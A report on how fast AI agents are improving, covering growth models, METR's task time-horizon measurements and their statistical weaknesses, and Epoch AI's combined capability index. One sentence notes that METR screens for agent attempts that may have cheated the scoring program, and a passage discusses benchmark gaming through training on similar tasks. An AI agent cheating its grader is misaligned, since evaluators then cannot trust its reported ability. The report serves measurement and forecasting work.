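# Which phase of progress agentic AI is in, and how to tell

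## The question and the shapes growth can take

AI agents are AI models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, with little human help. In 2019 the best models could do software tasks that take a skilled person a few seconds. By 2025 they succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about two and a half hours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 experts. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* puts the figure for the best model of early 2026 at 12 hours.

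Few people dispute that AI agents are improving quickly. They disagree about whether the rate of improvement is constant, stepped up once, is still rising, or has begun to fall. Curves that fit the same data so far can imply dates years apart for when an agent will do a month of someone's work.

### What an agent does

Developers make an agent by wrapping a model in software called scaffolding. The scaffolding gives the model tools, then runs a loop that returns the result of each action and prompts the model for the next one.

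Suppose an agent is fixing a program that fails one of its tests. It reads the error message, changes a line in the file responsible and runs the tests again. The first error is gone, but a second has appeared in another file that relied on the old behaviour. The agent undoes part of its fix and tries something else, keeping track of what it has already ruled out. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page kept by a non-profit that tests how well AI models work on their own, describes repeated debugging like this as the typical task of several hours. Each step in debugging depends on the ones before it. By contrast, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out.

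Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark is saturated once the best models solve nearly all its tasks, and it then no longer distinguishes between them. Much of the recent gain on benchmarks came from reinforcement learning, in which developers have a model attempt tasks and reward the attempts that succeed. This works most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and code. Reinforcement learning also helped produce reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, starts a new trend line at that date.

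Reasoning models can also use more computing power at run time, when they are answering questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of s1, a model whose scores on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions rose substantially when it had more time to compute each answer. An agent's ability therefore depends partly on how much its user is willing to spend on computing.

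### Five phases

Forecasters have no agreed definition of a "phase" of AI progress. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* has three trajectories, in which progress by 2030 has slowed, continued or taken off. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, worked out four for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. These divisions suit planning. They are less help in reading data that already exist, because neither separates a single step up in pace from a speed-up that keeps going. A division into five does:

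1. Steady exponential growth. The doubling time, which is the time a quantity takes to double, stays constant. The OECD's historical parallel is Moore's law, under which computing power on chips doubled about every two years for five decades.
2. Faster exponential growth after a one-off break. The doubling time drops once, within a few months, and then holds at its new value. A new training method could do this.
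3. Continuing acceleration. The doubling time keeps getting shorter.
4. Slowdown towards a ceiling. The doubling time lengthens until growth more or less stops. Passenger aircraft went through this: their speed climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.
5. Growth driven by AI's own research. AI systems do enough of the work of improving AI that progress would be visibly slower without them.

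Growth driven by AI's own research is defined by its cause rather than its shape, unlike the other kinds, and it can take almost any shape. The data would show a one-off break if AI help doubled the speed of research once and then stopped improving, but a continuing acceleration if that help grew with every new model. This kind of growth is also a weaker condition than recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors with little or no human work.

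Two of these shapes, breaks and accelerations, overlap, because a series of breaks amounts to an acceleration over a long enough period. DNA sequencing, the OECD's parallel for accelerating progress, improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020 because new sequencing methods kept arriving, and each one was a break.

### The formulas

Let $A$ be any chosen measure of ability and $t$ be time. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent multiplication by equal factors, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100.

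| Shape | Formula | On a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $A = a + bt$ | Rises, but ever less steeply |
| Exponential | $A = A_0 \cdot 2^{t/D}$, with doubling time $D$ | A straight line |
| Superexponential (here a double exponential) | $A = A_0^{e^{ct}}$, with $A_0 > 1$ | Curves upward without end |
| Hyperbolic | $A = A_0/(1 - t/t^*)^p$ | Curves upward and turns vertical at the date $t^*$ |
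| Logistic | $A = K/(1 + ce^{-kt})$, with ceiling $K$ | Nearly straight at first, then bends over and flattens at $K$ |
| Two lines joined at a breakpoint $t_b$ | $\log A = a + bt$ before $t_b$; $\log A = a + bt_b + b'(t - t_b)$ after it | Two straight lines with a corner |

Most of these come out of one equation, which economists use for growth and which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes as his starting point:

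$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

The left side is how fast ability is growing. The exponent $r$ sets how strongly present ability feeds back into further growth. With $r = 0$, there is no feedback and growth is linear. With $r = 1$, doubling $A$ doubles the speed of growth, so growth is exponential. With $r$ above 1, doubling $A$ more than doubles the speed, and the result is a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

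When $r = 2$, each doubling takes half as long as the last. Ord retells a model of this kind from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers running on the chips they were improving. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the researchers then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then half a year, and so on. In this model, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

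Ord points out that superexponential growth need not reach infinity in finite time. If $dA/dt = A \log A$, growth outruns every exponential, but $A$ stays finite at every date. He argues that this is the normal case for AI improving AI, because each cycle of designing a model, training it and putting it to work takes time. A true singularity would need that time to shrink quickly towards zero, and pre-training a large model still takes weeks or months. So a hyperbola may describe a stretch of data well, but the date at which it reaches infinity is a poor forecast.

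The logistic equation multiplies exponential growth by one extra factor, giving $dA/dt = kA(1 - A/K)$, where $K$ is the ceiling. While $A$ is far below $K$, that factor is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. When $A$ reaches half of $K$, the percentage growth rate has halved.

Analysts add breakpoints to a fit without relying on a theory of growth. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* places one in April 2024. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model, rose about 90% faster after that date than before. Some analysts fit two separate lines instead, which allows for a jump at the break as well as a change in slope.

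### From doubling time to yearly growth

A doubling time of $D$ months means growth by a factor of $2^{12/D}$ a year.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 3.3 times | about 11 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times |
| 3.6 months | about 10 times | about 100 times |

Halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor, so "twice as fast" is a much bigger claim than it sounds. The choice of starting date matters just as much. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has three doubling times for the length of task that agents can do: 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Those come to roughly 3.6, 7 and 17 times a year. (METR rounds 196 days up to 7 months, which is why people usually quote the first figure as 3.3.)

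A doubling time that falls as the window narrows is what an acceleration would produce. A single break in 2024 would produce it too.

### What each phase predicts

Benchmark curves alone often won't show which phase agentic AI is in, so it helps to ask what else should be true in each phase. In the table, "research speed-up" means how many times faster AI progress is because AI systems help with the research.

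| Phase | Benchmark trends | Real work | Inputs | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential growth | One straight line on a logarithmic axis | Use and revenue grow by a similar factor each year | Computing power and spending grow at their usual rates | Small, or roughly constant |
| Faster growth after a one-off break | Two straight lines, perhaps with a jump between them | A step up, then steady growth at the new rate | A new method, or a change in spending, near the date of the break | May rise once, or not at all |
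| Continuing acceleration | The line keeps curving upward | Yearly growth factors themselves rise | Inputs speed up, or each unit of input yields more | May be rising, but need not be |
| Slowdown towards a ceiling | Gains shrink even on tests with plenty of hard tasks left | Growth continues while users catch up, then fades | Spending yields less, or chips, power or data run short | Flat, or too weak to offset harder problems |
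| Growth driven by AI's own research | Progress faster than the growth of inputs explains | AI laboratories' own work changes first | No matching jump in computing power or staff | Well above 1, and rising if the loop feeds itself |

The real-work column can be misleading when it combines companies. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted in spring 2026 that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Even if each company kept growing at the same rate, their combined revenue would grow faster each year because Anthropic would make up more of the total.

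### How long two phases can look alike

A year of data is often too little to tell one phase from another. Two trends could both start with a doubling time of four months, with one keeping that pace while each doubling in the other takes 10% less time than the one before. The second trend is hyperbolic growth with $r$ at about 1.15, and its formula reaches infinity at month 40. After a year, the steady trend has grown 8 times and the accelerating one about 10 times. That gap is too small to detect with current measurement error. METR's upper error bound for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, was 2.3 times the central estimate. After two years, the steady trend has grown 64 times and the accelerating one about 415 times, a difference that is hard to miss.

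A coming plateau is just as hard to see. A logistic curve that starts at 1% of its ceiling, again doubling every four months, takes about 14 months to reach 10%. A pure exponential would be at 11% by then. METR does not fit logistic curves to its data for this reason, because when only the early part of the curve is available, tiny differences between data points change the estimated ceiling enormously. The absence of a visible bend is therefore weak evidence against a ceiling a year or two ahead.

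It is also easy to read too much into a single model. Claude Mythos Preview, announced by Anthropic in spring 2026, looked like six months of progress in two months on the company's own version of the ECI. Todd offered four explanations, which span the phases. The result might have been a fluke on an unchanged trend, or the product of one unusually large training run. Agents might have begun to learn general skills that carry over to longer and longer tasks. Or AI might already have been speeding up Anthropic's researchers. Todd thought the fluke and the large training run were most likely, but he couldn't rule out any of the four.

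Later data changed the picture, partly because of which models they covered. The blogger Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue that progress took a single step at Mythos and otherwise kept the same pace. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule that reading out.

### Accelerating on which axis?

Whether progress is accelerating also depends on what the vertical axis measures. METR's time horizon, which measures agents by the length of task they can do, grows exponentially in hours, but its logarithm follows a straight line that shows no acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes the logarithm before fitting a trend, so a "linear" trend there is exponential growth in hours, and an "exponential" one is double exponential. Percentage scores can make progress seem to slow. They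 cannot pass 100%, so a benchmark that models eventually master flattens at the top however fast the models are improving.

We also can't tell from the inputs which axis is the right one. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, grows about tenfold a year. They get this by multiplying yearly gains of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from investment and 3 times from algorithms, then rounding down. They point out that this exponential growth could produce linear growth in new abilities, exponential growth, or something in between, depending on how steeply returns diminish.

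This report therefore defines the five phases by a convention in which pace is the slope of the logarithm of the time horizon, or the number of ECI points gained per year, so steady progress is a straight line on either axis. For the ECI this is purely a convention, because its points have no natural zero and so no doubling time. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reported METR's November 2026 finding that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That figure compares two slopes in index points per year, so it does not mean that the models became 1.9 times as capable.

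## Measuring agents by the length of task they can do

Most arguments about how fast agents are improving rely on METR's time horizon, the length of task that an agent can do at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a person, and METR finds that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, had a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had one of about 12 hours, as Lee reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

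Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed measuring agents by task length because it was unclear what ordinary benchmark scores meant for the real world. An employer who sees a coding test score rise from 60% to 70%, for example, learns little about what work the agent can do. METR's blog post of the same title (2025) explains why length is a sensible stand-in for difficulty. Agents seemed to have the skills for most single steps but struggled to string many steps together. The time human experts took on a task also strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it.

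### From a set of tasks to a horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks. The version it used for most of 2026, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. A typical task is to implement a function or train a classifier, and each comes with a program that checks whether the result passes.

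METR then hires professionals and times them doing the tasks as fast as they can, with broadly the same instructions and tools as the agents. About four people usually attempt each task. METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is an average on a logarithmic scale. If one person took one hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours long. For 29% of the tasks there are no usable human times, so METR relies on an expert's estimate, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two Berkeley statisticians.

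To test an agent, METR first tries out the scaffolding on a small separate set of tasks, then has the agent attempt every task in the main set six to eight times. Each attempt either passes or fails. Language models and keyword searches flag attempts in which the agent may have cheated the scoring program, and human reviewers decide how to handle those attempts. The whole evaluation takes at least one or two weeks.

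METR now has a success rate for each task and a human time for each task, and it fits a curve through them. In a research note of March 2026, METR gives the formula as

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person time $t$. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The slope $\beta$ controls how quickly $p$ falls as tasks get longer. For each model, METR chooses the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to tasks that resemble each other, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

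Solving the formula for $t$ gives the horizon at any success rate:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t_{80\%} = h\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

METR calculates each model's horizon without using its release date, then plots the horizons against release dates. Nguyen and Fithian, who criticise other parts of the method, point out that the exponential growth in the chart is therefore a finding rather than an assumption.

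To get a confidence interval, METR draws a new set of task families at random from the original set, with repeats allowed. It does the same for the tasks within each family and the attempts at each task, and fits the curve again. Repeating this many times shows how far the horizon would move if METR had happened to pick other tasks.

### Claude Opus 4.6 as an example

METR's estimate of the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes, or 719 minutes. Its 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes. The second formula then gives the slope:

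$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(719/70)} \approx 0.6$$

This curve is shallow, with each doubling of task length cutting the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by only about a third.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% |

The same formula would put the 99% horizon at about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish horizons at that level, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

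A predicted success rate of 50% also hides a lot of variation between tasks. METR examined GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent passed about a third of them every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone with a particular two-hour job in mind therefore learns less from the horizon than they might expect from the 50% figure.

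Some readers prefer the 80% horizon because they think 50% is too low a bar for useful work. The choice matters less for measuring pace, because models with the same $\beta$ have 80% horizons that are the same fraction of their 50% horizons, so both trends have the same doubling time. This roughly holds for Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5's first published horizons as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. The 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon, as it is for Opus 4.6.

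The uncertainty is a bigger problem. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings, which is over 13 months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. David Rein of METR said on Twitter that his colleagues meant it when they called the measurement "extremely noisy".

The upper end is so loose because METR needs tasks that the model fails to locate its horizon, and Opus 4.6 failed too few. *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a post by a METR staff member, counts 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths above 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four of those reliably. When the random redrawing leaves out some of the few failures, the fitted curve can shift far to the right because little remains to constrain it. The set has no task longer than 30 hours,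 so a horizon of 66 hours is an extrapolation to lengths that METR never tested.

Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than these intervals suggest. The intervals include the uncertainty from which tasks were chosen, but METR tests each model on mostly the same tasks. If those tasks happen to be easy for AI, they are likely to be easy for several models. Lee thinks Opus 4.6 was certainly better than the models before it, but that nobody could tell by how much.

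### The published values, from 2025 to TH2

The March 2025 version used 170 tasks and found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 56 minutes.

In January 2026, METR replaced this with TH1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing or easy to cheat on. The number of tasks of 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then remeasured 14 of its 33 models. The table shows some of the results as published that January.

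| Model | 50% horizon, original tasks | 50% horizon, TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 1 hour 34 minutes | 2 hours 1 minute | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 18 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes | +11% |

None of these models had changed, but the estimates fell for the older ones and rose for the newer ones, which made the trend steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (confidence interval 107 to 161). METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty and considers the new set an improvement. Even so, this is the clearest evidence that the choice of tasks can change the measured pace of progress as well as the level.

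METR also changed the software it uses to run the agents and measured the effect of that change separately. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while o3's fell from 94 minutes to 78. Some of this was chance, because results vary between runs. METR found a statistically significant difference for only two of the five models, o3 and GPT-4o, and both had done better with the old software.

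Less than a year after its release, TH1.1 could no longer reliably measure the longest time horizons. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. The model's 80% horizon was still within range, and Naam puts it at 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced the replacement, TH2, on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on METR's site. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than any in the old set. It also added more open-ended tasks, including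 tests of judgement, on which the models did worse.

The latest values come from a report in The Information, cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they could finish was doubling about every 3.6 months. This bears out a prediction in *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, which, after Opus 4.6, no longer considered it plausible that agents would still be failing half of all 24-hour tasks ten months later.

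The 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and the working week for GPT-6 Astra don't give a reliable growth rate, because they come from different sets of tasks. Switching to TH1.1 had changed GPT-5's figure by 55% even though the model was the same. The doubling times are easier to compare. TH2's doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is just inside the interval METR had already published for the trend since 2023. This result therefore extends the known trend to much longer tasks, but it is too close to the old estimate to establish a faster trend. The comparison doesn't show whether particular 2026 models rose above the trend.

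Longer tasks also make human completion times harder to measure. Each attempt at a week-long task takes a week of an expert's time, and yields no completion time if the expert fails. METR already had this problem with TH1.1, where the number of tasks of 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number of those with measured human times fell from six to five.

### Errors that move the level and errors that move the slope

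Some errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people would make the horizons wrong without changing the doubling time. If every task really takes a person half as long as METR estimates, then every model's horizon is also half as long, and the line on the logarithmic chart shifts down but keeps the same slope.

The slope of the line changes only if the error depends on the length of the task. If a task with recorded length $t$ has a true length of $c\,t^{a}$, then a model with a recorded horizon of $h$ has a true horizon of $c\,h^{a}$. A recorded doubling time of $D$ then corresponds to a true doubling time of $D/a$, and the constant $c$ affects only the level of the line. With $a = 0.9$, for example, a recorded doubling time of 3.6 months would mean a true doubling time of 4 months.

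ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how various errors in the human times would affect the horizons. If the people METR timed were all unusually fast or slow, by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. This makes sense, because a task that defeats half the people who try it is harder than you would guess from the times of the half who succeed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of these variations.

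ErnestScribbler couldn't test one bias that could change the slope. METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people. If so, a task recorded as 10 hours might take a more typical professional 15, while the times for short tasks would be about right. The exponent $a$ would then be above 1, and true progress would be faster than METR's chart shows. Testing this requires data on who attempted which task, which ErnestScribbler has requested from METR.

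METR's March 2026 note covers the choices made in the analysis itself. Most of the alternative choices lower the newest model's 50% horizon and have a smaller effect on older models' horizons.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the newest models | Effect on older models |
|---|---|---|
| Use another reasonable curve | 50% horizon falls by up to 35%; 80% horizon rises by up to 100% | Generally smaller |
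| Use only the private tasks | Opus 4.6 falls by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes | Mostly within 5–10%, up or down |
| Correct for noise in the human times | Opus 4.6 falls by roughly 25–40%, with great uncertainty | Little effect before Opus 4.5 |
| Count no task as longer than 8 hours | 50% horizon falls by 10–15% | Smaller |
| Remove the regularization error | 50% horizon falls by up to 20% | The weakest models rise |

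METR corrected the regularization error on 3 March 2026. Regularization is a penalty that analysts add to a fit to keep its parameters from becoming extreme. METR's penalty pulled $\beta$ towards zero and made every curve slightly too shallow. Most of a strong model's data come from tasks shorter than its horizon, so a shallower curve through those data reaches 50% at a longer task length, and the estimated horizon is too long. For a weak model, most of the data come from tasks longer than its horizon, and the estimate is too short. The error therefore made the trend a little too steep. The figure of 11 hours 59 minutes for Opus 4.6 includes the correction, but the January values in the earlier table do not.

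The choice of curve can also distort horizon estimates, for a similar reason. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail even those that should be trivial for them. The fitting method heavily penalizes confident predictions that are wrong, so these failures make the whole curve shallower. METR demonstrated the effect by editing the results of Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the edited results were strictly better, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled.

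METR tried about ten replacements for the curve. One capped success at 99.5%, others used different S-shapes, and a few made no assumption about the shape. METR compared them by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and checking how well each method predicted the missing results. The best method, also one of the simplest, kept the logistic curve but used a single slope $\beta$ for all models. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this with their own tests, where the shared slope beat METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures. With the shared slope, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 would be about 8 hours 20 minutes.

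METR's analyst felt least sure about the noise in the human times. A single person's time on a task is within a factor of three of the true length about 80% of the time, and an expert's estimate is within a factor of four equally often. Some tasks rank among the longest because someone happened to be slow or an expert guessed too high, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, or 5 hours 20 minutes on the private tasks alone. The method is shaky, because the extra noise had no effect in some simulations and more than doubled the horizon in others.

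All of these figures are within the original interval of 5 to 66 hours, so METR was right to call it wide, but nearly all are in its lower part. Most of the reasonable alternatives would reduce the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6.

Using the private-task figure for Opus 4.6 changes the estimated pace of progress slightly over three years but much more over a few months. From GPT-4 at 4 minutes to Opus 4.6 at 12 hours is about 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. With the private-task figure of 7 hours 11 minutes, it is one every 5.2 months. Lee notes that Opus 4.6 had twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, which was only two months older, so the doubling time between them was two months. If Opus 4.6 drops to the private-task figure and GPT-5.2 stays where it was, that doubling time becomes nearly eight months.

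The errors are largest for whichever model is closest to handling the longest tasks in the set, and people usually look to the newest model for signs that progress is speeding up or slowing down. Adding harder tasks fixes the problem for today's models, but it will return with later ones.

Nguyen and Fithian found a different distortion in the middle of the scale. Using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, they estimated how hard each task is for AI and compared that with how long it takes a person. Difficulty rises with length over most of the range, but hardly at all between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

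This could affect the slope. GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023, and OpenAI's o1 had one of 40 minutes in December 2024, so leading models crossed the easy stretch between those dates. Some of the growth in that period may have required less improvement in ability. If horizons in hours then kept growing at the same rate, the models must have been gaining ability faster than before. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in hours, but they argue that a given increase in hours doesn't reflect the same gain in ability everywhere on the scale.

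### Objections to the tasks and the testers

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes much further than the statisticians. He thinks we can learn "almost nothing" from METR's chart about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

His first complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic, and METR's own paper supports him. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for open-ended work or judgement about what counts as a good result. The agent never has to coordinate or compete with other agents. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes as heavily as real work can.

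METR agrees with most of this. It describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work, and found in the original paper that agents did worse on the messier ones. In later work, agents scored substantially lower when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. METR also warns that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do a day of a professional's job. The people it times have no prior context for each task, so an 8-hour task is closer to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in a day. Someone who already knows the project would be faster, and Naam mentions estimates that a specialist could be as much as ten times as fast.

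METR does defend the trend. When it measured horizons in other domains, it found similar exponential growth from very different starting levels. If this holds generally, Witkin's objection is strong against using the chart to decide which jobs AI can do now, but weaker against using it to judge the pace of progress. The objection would also apply to pace if AI were improving more slowly at messy work than at clean tasks, and no analysis of METR's own task set can rule that out.

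Witkin's second complaint is that the people METR timed are a very small and biased sample of its peers. METR replies that they are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and that most of them went to one of the world's top 100 universities. This shows that they were competent, not that they were typical, and if anything it suggests that an average programmer would need longer. But if METR's people are faster than average by the same factor on every task, the doubling time is unaffected. The small sample is a bigger problem for the longest tasks, since 26 of the 31 longest in TH1.1 have estimated lengths.

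Shashwat Goel raised a narrower problem in *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from late 2025. The best models of that year had horizons between one and four hours, and METR's original set had only 14 tasks in that range. With so few tasks near the horizon, a company could raise its model's score by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. The Decoder misreported 14 as the number of tasks in the whole test, which had 170.

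METR's check using only private tasks is the closest thing to a test of this. About 15% of the tasks in TH1.1 are public, with a request that nobody train on them, and including them made little difference for most models. The exception was Opus 4.6, which scored higher with them. Nearly all of the gain came from RE-Bench, five machine-learning research problems that are all public. The success rate on one of them went from 0% with Opus 4.5 to 100% with Opus 4.6, and on three others it went from 50% or less to at least 86%.

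Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench problems. Patient optimisation helps on those problems, and Opus 4.6 is good at it elsewhere too. METR therefore treats the scores as genuine, but a handful of tasks accounted for nearly five hours of the model's 12-hour time horizon.

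## Measuring agents by a combined score

METR's time horizon covers software and a few related fields. Analysts use ordinary benchmarks to get a wider view, but no single benchmark stays useful long enough to show a trend.

Besides saturating at the top, a benchmark can be so hard that a weak model and a much weaker one both score about 0%. Epoch AI points out that a benchmark separates only the models in the middle of its score range, and that models now pass through that range very quickly. GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The reasoning models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

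*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by linking benchmarks. Some models have been tested on both an old benchmark and a harder new one, and their results put both benchmarks on a common scale. Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

### How the ECI works

Each model $m$ gets one number for its ability, $C_m$. Each benchmark $b$ gets a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and $\sigma$, the S-shaped curve from METR's formula, turns these into a predicted score:

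$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope controls how fast scores rise with ability, so a benchmark with a steep slope goes from nearly unsolved to saturated with a small increase in ability.

This is close to an item response model, which examiners use to compare students who took different exams. The main difference from METR's method is that the ECI estimates difficulty from the scores themselves, not from how long tasks take humans.

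Suppose two models have taken the same two benchmarks:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 73% | 5% |
| Newer model | 95% | 73% |

Running the S-curve backwards turns 5%, 73% and 95% into about −3, 1 and 3. The scale needs a starting point, so we set the easy benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. The older model then has ability 1 and the newer one 3. On the hard benchmark, the same two-unit difference in ability moves the result from −3 to 1, a gain of 4, so the slope is 2. Its difficulty $D$ follows from $2(3 - D) = 1$, which gives 2.5.

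A third model's developer tests it only on the hard benchmark, where it scores 95%. Solving $2(C - 2.5) = 3$ gives it an ability of 4. This puts it on the same scale as the older model, although it was never tested on the easy benchmark. A rise from 73% to 95% corresponds to two units of ability on the easy benchmark but only one on the hard benchmark.

When a model scores near the top of a benchmark, small errors in the score can substantially change its estimated ability. If a few faulty questions had held the newer model to 93% on the easy benchmark, its estimated ability would have been 2.6, and its gain over the older model would have been about a fifth smaller.

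Ho and colleagues did this with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the number they would have had if every model had been tested on every benchmark, so they chose the abilities, difficulties and slopes that fit best overall. The fit doesn't determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit, so they set both using WinoGrande, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI later rescaled the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, this doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

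Reducing each model to one number loses some information. Ho and colleagues found that this number accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with results for more than 40 models. But Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Because models' strengths differ in this way, the combined score also depends on which benchmarks are included. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any questions.

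The scores are also considerably uncertain. Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which is a third as wide as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Epoch AI has since moved the index to a Bayesian model. Barry says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

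### Anthropic's index and METR's

Anthropic's version of the ECI, the AECI, differs mainly in the models it covers. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that the series METR examined in autumn 2026 included three internal models better than any the public had seen. Including internal models can change a trend. Zvi notes that adding recent ones raised the estimated speed-up at Anthropic from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

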